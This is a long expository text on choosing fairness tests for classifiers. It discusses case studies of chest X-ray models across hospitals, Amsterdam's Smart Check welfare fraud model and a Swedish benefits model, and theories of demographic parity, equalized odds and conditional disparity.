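This standard compares classifiers by their error rate in the group where each does worst. A classifier that misses 12% of disease in one group and 18% in the other is therefore better than one that misses 20% in both. Raising one group's error rate to match the other's never improves a classifier's ranking. But the standard doesn't limit the gap between groups, so error rates of 12% and 18% rank the same as 2% and 18%. Someone also has to decide which kind of error to count.

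Levelling down, where a gap narrows because the better-off group does worse, is a good objection to closing a gap by any available means, but gaps are still worth measuring. An auditor can guard against it by publishing each group's error rates before and after a correction, so that readers can see whether any group benefited.

### Moving to another hospital

Corrections can close gaps between groups without levelling down, at least in the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 classifiers on the Boston images. Ordinary classifiers for detecting an enlarged heart had rates of missed disease that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Some corrected classifiers closed this gap while keeping about the same overall AUC.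 However, on the "no finding" task, classifiers with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Classifiers that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

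A classifier can also become unfair when it is used on a different collection of images. One trained on Stanford images had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women on those images. On the Boston images, its rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Part of this change may come from the cutoff, which the researchers chose separately for each collection.

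They suspected that classifiers use signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts, and that these shortcuts fail at new hospitals. They froze each trained network and tested how well a simple model could predict the patient's group from the network's internal features. Choosing the classifier whose features were least predictive of the group led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap where it was trained. Glocker and colleagues caution that a network can contain information about race without using it to detect disease, so the test does not prove that a particular classifier takes a shortcut. It may still help in choosing between classifiers before anyone has data from the new hospital.

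### When a disease becomes more common

The frequency of a disease can also change within a single hospital. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that if only the frequency changes within each group, a classifier's selection rates change but its error rates stay the same. Such a change can therefore alter the result of a disparate impact test, which compares selection rates, but not of a disparate mistreatment test, which compares error rates.

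Suppose a classifier's positive class is disease, and in both groups it detects 80% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. Each group has 1,000 patients a year. In the first year, 200 patients in each group are ill. In the second year, the number of ill patients in group B doubles to 400, while group A still has 200.

| | Group A, both years | Group B, first year | Group B, second year |
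|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Sick patients flagged | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Disease missed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 67% | 67% | 84% |

The classifier passes the impact test in the first year and fails it in the second, although it has not changed and is no worse at detecting disease in either group. Predictive parity fails too. Equalized odds holds in both years because each error rate is calculated only among sick patients or only among healthy ones, so it does not depend on how many patients are sick or healthy.

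Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier cannot keep equal selection rates through such a change unless the shifts in the two groups offset each other exactly. With the error rates in this example, disease would have to increase by the same number of percentage points in both groups. To keep selection rates equal, a hospital would have to keep adjusting its cutoffs, and in this example it would miss more disease in group B as the disease spreads there.

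The result holds only if sick patients in each group look the same on an X-ray as before, and healthy patients do too. An outbreak that brings in many early, faint cases would break this assumption, as would a new scanner. Asiaee and Aryan tested their predictions on artificial data and on tables of data about people, resampled so that the assumption held. In the artificial data, the gap in error rates stayed near 3 percentage points, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to more than 20. These experiments confirm the mathematics but do not show how often the assumption holds in hospitals.

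Hospitals usually differ in more than how common a disease is. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, when researchers tested them on outside data. A hospital that buys a classifier therefore needs to measure error rates on its own patients, even if the developer equalized those rates elsewhere.

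The theorem also helps explain why the gap in underdiagnosis shrank on the adjusted test sets from Boston. Changing only the number of healthy patients cannot alter the share of sick patients whom a classifier misses, so the gap probably shrank because the adjustment also changed the mix of ages and illnesses among the sick patients.

### Vision-language models

Some newer systems learn from X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels, and users can ask them about a disease in words. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero on five collections of X-rays. In the Boston data, it repeated the earlier pattern of more underdiagnosis among women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40.

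The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. Radiologists had supplied the reference labels for these images, so errors by labeling software cannot explain the results. CheXzero detected three conditions, including effusions, about as accurately as the three radiologists or more accurately, but its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race. The racial comparison probably includes few Black patients, since only about 5% of the full Stanford collection comes from them.

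A test of a vision-language model on 39,053 chest X-rays from Spain covered 48 findings. The miss rate differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 by more than 20 points for 45 findings. A second vision-language model gave similar results. Both are specialist medical systems, so a general-purpose chatbot that can read images would need its own test.

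A hospital considering such a system has to compare it with its own radiologists, who also miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Based on the Stanford figures, a hospital that relied on CheXzero for first readings could detect as much disease as before and still widen the gap in missed disease between groups.

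## Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam

Smart Check was a classifier that picked out welfare applications to investigate. Amsterdam's welfare department compared it with the department's own staff before deciding whether to rely on it. Between 2019 and 2023 the city built Smart Check, tested it for bias, corrected it and ran it on live applications.

Officials had good reason to be careful. In a scandal over child care benefits, the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The city gave Smart Check's code and documents to journalists from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports when they asked. It also ran the journalists' tests on applicants' data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Their story appears in Pulitzer Center's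 *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and their calculations in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### The decision and the model

A caseworker reads every application for welfare in Amsterdam and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

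Smart Check would replace the caseworker's first review of an application. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

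The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

An official can see from each curve how much a given answer raises or lowers the risk score. The model flagged applications with a score above 0.56.

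The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted its staff could interpret differently. This label is less reliable than whether a weapon was found or a payment was missed. The data also had selective labels, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

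### Which wrongful flags to count

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model. The positive class is "investigation-worthy", so a false positive is an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged. The false positive share is the number of false positives in a group divided by the total number of applicants in that group.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
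| Selection rate | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 33% |
| False positive share | 14% | 18% |

The model failed both the impact test and equalized odds. The same figures imply that it missed 56% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. The false positive and false negative rates therefore both favored Dutch applicants, as they favored white defendants in COMPAS. Only the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants.

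The city decided to equalize the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant and that groups should bear this burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is not among the five measures of Zafar and colleagues, but it is closely related to them. If p is a group's base rate, then

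false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p) = selection rate × false discovery rate

This measure is practical because an auditor can calculate it from the number of applicants and the results of the investigations, without knowing what an investigator would have found among the applicants the model did not flag.

The drawback of equalizing the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, is that it allows a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. In the data behind the table, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the false positive share were 14% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The gap is much smaller among ordinary applicants, few of whom need investigating.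 With base rates of 8% and 5%, equal shares would make the false positive rate only about 3% higher in one group than in the other.

### Reweighting the training data

To test the first model in practice, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

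The team also measured the existing process in the same way, which few organizations do. Caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, falling more often on women and on Dutch nationals.

The team then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose that 500 past cases concern people with a Western nationality, of whom 200 were investigation-worthy, and 500 concern people with a non-Western nationality, of whom 300 were. A model trained on these cases learns that anything associated with a non-Western nationality is a sign of trouble. A common method gives each combination of group and label the weight

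(cases expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual cases)

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 250/200 = 1.25 | 250/300 = 0.83 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 250/300 = 0.83 | 250/200 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group is labelled investigation-worthy, so a feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. The city's weights followed this pattern. The finished model does not need nationality as an input.

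Reweighting addresses unequal rates of wrongful flags only indirectly. It removes the difference in base rates between groups from the training data, which mainly brings their selection rates closer together. The rates of wrongful flags may still differ, depending on how well the model predicts for each group, so the developer has to test the result.

In the city's test, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew.

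The model would have looked less fair on the other measures. The gap in false discovery rates widened, and if the rate was still higher for Dutch applicants, as seems likely, the model must have continued to flag non-Dutch applicants more often. It would therefore still have failed the impact test, though probably by less. The impossibility results rule out satisfying every measure at once, but flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants can narrow the gaps in selection rates and false positive rates together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

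Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

The pilot took place between spring and late summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The gaps reappeared, mostly in reverse:

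| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | More wrongful flags for Dutch | 30% more likely for non-Dutch | About equal | More likely for Dutch |
| Sex | More wrongful flags for women | 14% more likely for men | Still more likely for men | 22% more likely for women |

The model therefore failed by the city's own measure. It would probably also have failed a comparison of false positive rates, since the two measures are nearly equal when most applicants have done nothing wrong. The disparate impact test could have given a different result, because it also includes justified flags, and a group with fewer wrongful flags may have more justified ones.

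The model was not efficient either. It increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely than a caseworker's to turn up a problem. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. For example, if half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications were investigation-worthy, and the two sets differed in no other way, a new application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy.

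A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the reversal, which nobody has fully explained. The weights corrected a pattern among people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, and that pattern may not exist among all applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed in two years. The investigators' own judgment may be part of the cause too. Smart Check's wrongful flags in the pilot fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' had, which could happen if staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants once an investigation began.

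Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a rate about 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about 4%. So the pilot could reveal a twofold difference between large groups, but it could not measure modest differences reliably. For a subgroup of 200 people with a wrongful flag rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The journalists' analysis also covered eight characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

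When the city reran parts of the analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its published bias report.

### A random sample in Sweden

Amsterdam had no random sample of applicants to show how common problems were in each group. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had one for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2017, it investigated 1,047 randomly chosen people and 5,082 chosen by a machine learning model. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* compares several fairness measures on those decisions. Each figure below is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

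| | Women / men | Foreign / Swedish background | No degree / degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Over 1.5 | Nearly 2.5 | 3.3 |
| False positive rate | Over 1.7 | 2.4 | Over 3 |
| Share of flagged people who had made a mistake | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

Whether the model was unfair to people with a foreign background depends on the measure. They were much more likely than people with a Swedish background to be investigated without having made a mistake, but the agency could reply that its flags were right more often for them. It can't make that argument about women, because the model selected them more often than men and was wrong about them more often, even though they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample.

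The agency's fairness procedure would nevertheless have approved the model's treatment of women. In its first step, a group passes unless its share of the flagged people is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the flags could have fallen almost to 22% without failing this step, with about 3.5 times as many women as men under investigation. The agency also argued that a wrongful flag is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. This argument is hard to reconcile with the agency having a procedure for distributing flags fairly.

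Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY then closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The agency told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it wanted to check the model against the EU's new AI rules. It also said it had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report absences directly.

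### Whether to score applicants at all

The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to improve Smart Check, though he conceded that Amsterdam could not say for certain that the system did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

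Some critics had objected before there were any results. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, records only that the council "provided valuable input".

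Neither fairness test resolves this objection. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 30 of whom are committing fraud, and in each group a classifier catches 24 of the 30 but also flags 48 honest people. The classifier passes both tests because its results are the same for both groups, yet two-thirds of the people it flags are honest. Someone has to decide whether catching 24 people justifies investigating 48 others. For Smart Check, the 3% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the model also looked for innocent errors that could later leave an applicant in debt.

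Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The pilot could not rule this out, because 1,600 applications are far too few to check such small groups. But his main objection was that a city should not use data about past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied.

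Others involved in the debate thought the city was holding the algorithm to a higher standard than its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not dispute this, and said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

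That criticism of what the city did next is fair, but it was not a reason to keep a model that performed no better. In *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, City of Amsterdam officials said that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff do not ask about religion or origin. Neither safeguard would reveal a gap like the one the Smart Check team found, because finding one requires comparing outcomes by group. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

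## What decides which test fits

The seven cases differ in what the label records, whose outcomes are unknown and what harm a mistake does. The table compares them and gives each test's result where one exists.

| Decision | Effect on people selected | Label | Trust in the label | Missing from the data | Worst error for the individual | Impact test | Mistreatment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
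| Whom to hire | Helps | Performance at work | Fair, though supervisors' ratings can be biased | How rejected applicants would have done | Rejecting someone who could do the job | Identifies practices an employer must justify | Rarely possible |
| Whom to stop for a weapon | Burdens | Weapon found | High | People whom officers let pass | Stopping an unarmed person | Large gap per resident, smaller per arrest | Not possible from stop records |
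| Whom to detain before trial | Burdens | New arrest within two years | Fair for violent crime, lower for drug crime | Unsolved crimes | Detaining someone who would not reoffend | COMPAS flagged 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants | False positive rates of 45% and 23% |
| Whom to lend to | Helps those who repay | Serious missed payments | High | Refused applicants with no other debts | Refusing someone who would repay | Lower approval rates for minority applicants | More refusals of creditworthy Black people |
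| Whom to give extra care | Helps | Cost of care | Low | Illness that no doctor has diagnosed | Leaving out a sick patient | Higher selection rate for Black patients | Scores calibrated for cost but not for health |
| Which X-rays show disease | Helps the sick | Disease in the radiologist's report | Fair | Patients who had no X-ray | Missing a disease | Little use, because disease rates differ | Missed disease in 25% of sick Black and 19% of sick white patients |
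| Whom to investigate for welfare fraud | Burdens | Case judged "investigation-worthy" | Low | Applicants whom nobody investigated | Investigating an honest applicant | First model flagged 53% of non-Dutch and 35% of Dutch applicants | More wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants at first, then for Dutch ones |

### What separates the cases

The mistreatment test requires outcomes for both the people who were selected and those who were not. Employers and police forces usually lack this data, so only the impact test is available to them, even though it may not be the right one.

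Complete outcome records are not enough to choose a test either. Zafar and colleagues favor comparing error rates wherever an auditor can establish the true outcomes. An auditor following that rule at the hospital could have checked errors in predicting cost, because every patient's costs were on record.

Labels can be flawed in different ways, and each flaw needs its own remedy. Arrest records omit crimes the police never solved, and victim surveys can fill part of the gap. Medical costs are recorded accurately but are the wrong thing to measure, so a hospital can replace them with a measure of health. A record that a capable student dropped out for lack of money may be accurate, in which case better data won't change it, and someone has to decide whether the college should hold it against similar applicants.

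Which test fits depends partly on what entitles people to the good. Employers offer jobs to people who can do them, and hospitals offer care to people who need it. Equal opportunity suits both because it compares how often qualified or sick people from each group get what they have a claim to. Stops and fraud investigations are burdens, and people who have done nothing wrong have a claim to be spared them. The false positive rate suits these cases because it measures how often innocent people are wrongly flagged. Selection rates are the natural test for jury service because citizens have equal standing to serve, whatever their talents. A court that fills its jury pool mostly from one group has acted unfairly, even though there is no label to measure errors against.

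The choice of test matters less when the outcome is rare, as in the New York stops, than when it is common, as in the COMPAS data.

The hardest question in choosing a test is why base rates differ. Requiring equal rates of diagnosis only adds mistakes if effusions are more common in one group's X-rays. But equal rates of admission may be a reasonable response when one group has lower grades because it had worse schools. Most theories of when to use each test are about gaps caused by unequal opportunity, like the one in grades.

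### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, note that decision makers can rarely observe the qualities they care about. An employer wants to know how well an applicant understands the job but sees only years of experience. They distinguish the construct space (the qualities that should count), the observed space (the available measurements) and the decision space (the resulting decisions). Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about it.

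They describe two such assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get":** the measurements reflect the true qualities closely, so a difference between groups in the data is a real difference.
- **"We're all equal":** the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a difference in the data comes from the way someone measured them.

For example, a college admissions office might trust grades and test scores, or it might distrust them and cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

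Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of procedure. If the data are accurate, a college that treats applicants with similar records alike also treats applicants with similar abilities alike. If the groups are equal in ability, equal selection rates ensure that the whole process does not create a gap between them. But if the groups differ in ability, equal rates disadvantage the better-performing group, because some of its members lose places to less able applicants.

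The second assumption can also mean that the groups do differ today but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things like the neighborhood school. Friedler and colleagues combine the two readings because the mathematics is the same, but the reasons for accepting them are very different. The first reading is a claim about the accuracy of a test, which research could refute, while the second is a moral view about who should bear the consequences of bad schools.

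Reuben Binns concludes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the disagreement comes from these assumptions. People who want to treat similar individuals alike and people who want to treat groups alike may share the same idea of fairness and disagree only about whether the data are skewed.

### Deriving a test from each assumption

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, turned the two assumptions into a way of choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds. They say that a classifier amplifies disparity if

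gap in selection rates > gap in true rates

where the true rate is the share of a group for whom the ground truth, as opposed to the label, is positive. An assumption supports a test if every classifier that passes the test avoids amplification, and if the test never rules out a classifier that is always right about the truth.

If the groups' true rates are equal, any gap in selection rates amplifies the disparity between them, and only demographic parity prevents that. If the labels are accurate, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds cannot amplify disparity, because its gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is never more than 1. A perfect predictor also satisfies equalized odds.

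Either test can do harm if it is chosen on a wrong assumption. If the groups really differ, demographic parity forces the classifier to make mistakes, as Zhao and Gordon's bound shows. If the label is biased, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce the bias. In the earlier example of two groups that reoffend equally but face unequal policing, a perfect predictor of arrest satisfies equalized odds but flags the two groups at rates ten percentage points apart.

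Yeom and Tschantz reject predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, because it allows almost any gap between groups. The college could admit 95 applicants from group A, 57 of them qualified, and five from group B, three of them qualified. In both groups 60% of those admitted are qualified, yet group membership almost entirely determines who gets in. Calibrated scores can also produce a large gap from a trivial difference. If everyone in one group has a score of 0.50 and most people in the other have 0.51, a cutoff between the two selects most of the second group and nobody from the first.

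They consider both assumptions unrealistic and propose a compromise. Let α be the share of the gap in the labels that reflects a real difference. A classifier passes the α-disparity test if

gap in selection rates ≤ α × gap in base rates

With α at 0, this is demographic parity. With α at 1, the classifier may reproduce the whole gap in the labels but not add to it. The college's 80% classifier produces a gap of 18 points from a 30-point gap in base rates, so it passes if at least 60% of the gap in the labels is real. Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public discussion to determine α.

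Evaluators sometimes don't need to know α. COMPAS turned a 12-point gap in rearrest into a 24-point gap in medium and high scores, and Amsterdam's first model turned a gap of about 13 points into one of 18. Both models fail even if the labels are entirely accurate, so people who disagree about bias in arrests or investigations could still agree that these gaps need explaining.

Failing the test does not prove unfair treatment, however. When the imaginary lender described earlier applied one score threshold to everyone, the groups' approval rates differed by 25 points, while their repayment rates differed by only 20, because the threshold happened to fall where the groups differed most.

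The definition of amplification also doesn't depend on which group benefits. In the extra-care example, the perfect predictor of cost turned a ten-point gap in need into a six-point gap in places. It did not amplify disparity, but it favored the healthier group. An auditor who uses the α-disparity test therefore has to check separately which group benefits. Yeom and Tschantz present their tests as a reason to investigate a classifier and offer no algorithm for passing them, because forcing a classifier to pass could conceal the cause.

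### Deciding which gaps are unjust

Neither assumption settles what to do when a gap is real but has an unfair cause. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) adds an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, to the model of Friedler and colleagues. This separates measurement bias, which distorts the record of people's abilities, from "life's bias", which affects how far people get to develop those abilities.

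An example from Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. Suppose credit records show that women repay less reliably than men. If lenders give men extra time but record women's late payments as defaults, the records are wrong, which is measurement bias. If more women than men are single parents and have less money left at the end of the month, the records are right and the gap in repayment comes from life's bias. A woman who applies for a loan is not responsible for either bias, so on one view of justice neither should count against her.

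Hertweck and colleagues do not think every effect of life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for, but accept those that come from their own choices. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect natural talent, if social class does not determine them and the arrangement benefits the worst off. Some philosophers see nothing unjust in the advantage children get when their parents read to them at bedtime, even if the habit is more common in some cultures. A decision about statistical parity therefore depends on a theory of justice as well as on facts.

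The rule that seems to follow is that a decision maker should equalize selection rates if and only if

- the groups have equal potential at birth, and
- either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has produced the difference between them.

In hiring, that would cover two groups with equal potential as salespeople, where one group has less money, so its members take odd jobs while members of the other do unpaid internships.

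Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the rule does not hold in general, in either direction. A badly placed factory might make one neighborhood sicker than another whose residents were born equally healthy. The gap is unjust and both conditions hold, but equal selection rates for extra care would deny treatment to people the factory harmed. Conversely, a court has reason to draw jurors from every group at similar rates even if no injustice has affected their abilities. The kind of good on offer therefore matters as well as the cause of the gap. An unjust gap in qualifications can be a reason to give a group more places than its record would earn, while a group whose health has suffered unjustly has a claim to more than an equal share of places.

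Equal rates may also do little for the people a policy is meant to help. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases in which constraints intended to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. This happened in the hair-length hiring example, where short-haired women lost jobs because of a rule meant to help women.

### What European equality law adds

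The argument over unjust gaps resembles a legal one about formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means applying the same rules to everyone. Substantive equality means giving people a real chance, which can require an organization to change rules that work against historically disadvantaged groups. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law aims at substantive equality, and that error-based tests fit this aim poorly because a classifier that perfectly reproduces unequal labels passes them.

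Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their final school exams. It adjusted grades to match each school's past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. The algorithm worked as its designers intended when judged by how well it reproduced past results. After a public outcry, officials raised the marks to the grades teachers had predicted, but this did not reduce the inequality between schools.

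Wachter and colleagues contrast bias-preserving metrics with "bias-transforming" ones, which a perfect predictor does not automatically satisfy. Demographic parity is an example of the second kind. They accept either kind for diagnosing a disparity. Where the law promotes substantive equality, they recommend a bias-transforming metric for decisions about people in an area with a history of inequality. An organization that prefers equalized odds should be ready to justify preserving the inequality in its labels.

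Grazioso and colleagues explain that statistical parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination under EU law. In court, however, a disparity can support a presumption of discrimination, which shifts the burden of proof to the organization.

The recommendation is persuasive for exams and hiring, but not for diagnosis or the extra-care program. The better remedy for the extra-care program was a new label.

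### Conditional demographic disparity

For most decisions, Wachter and colleagues favor a measure between the two tests called conditional demographic disparity. It compares selection among people who are alike in some respect that the decision maker considers legitimate. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the applicants by the chosen factor, such as salary or the department they applied to.
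2. In each division, subtract the protected group's share of the acceptances from its share of the rejections. A positive result means that the group is overrepresented among the people turned down.
3. Average the results, weighting each division by its number of applicants.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the standard illustration. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. These are the figures for six of its departments:

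| Department | Women among those rejected | Women among those admitted | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 14.8% | −9.1 |
| B | 3.7% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| C | 65.6% | 62.7% | +2.9 |
| D | 46.7% | 48.7% | −2.0 |
| E | 68.4% | 63.9% | +4.5 |
| F | 47.5% | 52.2% | −4.7 |
| All six together | 46.1% | 32.5% | +13.6 |

The weighted average of the differences within the six departments is −2.0 points, slightly in women's favor. Women seem to be at a clear disadvantage when the departments are combined because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

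The measure connects the two tests. With no conditioning factor, zero disparity is the same as demographic parity. If the factor is the label itself, the measure compares people with the same recorded outcome, and zero disparity is the same as equalized odds. A factor such as salary or exam grades falls between these extremes. Such a factor also doesn't require outcomes for rejected people, so an employer could use the measure when it couldn't calculate error rates.

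The result then depends on which factor is chosen. Conditioning on department can show that individual departments at Berkeley treated women fairly, but not that a university was fair if it gave fewer places to subjects women preferred. A lender that conditions on salary treats unequal pay as legitimate. Grazioso and colleagues warn that a proxy for a protected characteristic can hide a disparity when used as the factor, and Wachter and colleagues admit that developers may choose whichever factor makes them look best. They want organizations to publish the factors along with the results, so affected people and regulators can challenge them. Publication would be an advantage over equalized odds, where the choice of label has the same effect but gets less attention.

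Even when a legitimate factor explains part of a gap between groups, equalizing the groups' rates among people who are similar on that factor may not be the best policy. For example, equalizing detention rates among Broward defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions would still have increased violent crime, by one estimate.

### Do error rates measure fairness at all?

Some philosophers object to using error rates to test fairness even when every label is true. Long argues that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness, because a decision maker owes each person a proper assessment of the evidence about that person.

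A false positive rate can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose that 100 defendants in a group will not reoffend, and a court flags 40 of them. The police then arrest another 100 people from the group for trivial offenses, and the court correctly rates them all low risk. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the court has not treated any of the original defendants better.

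Brian Hedden extended the attack to nearly every statistical criterion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms and uses all the relevant evidence, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Suppose that room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, and that room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the coins land exactly as often as their marks imply, the results are:

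| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predicted heads | 75% | 60% |

The predictor fails demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness.

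The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfair prediction. The coins in room B have chances closer to even, so anyone would make more mistakes about them. But the comparison with people is weakest here, because a coin's mark contains everything there is to know about its chances, while a thin credit file leaves out facts about a borrower that a lender could discover. When better evidence is obtainable, a high error rate is a sign that someone should collect it.

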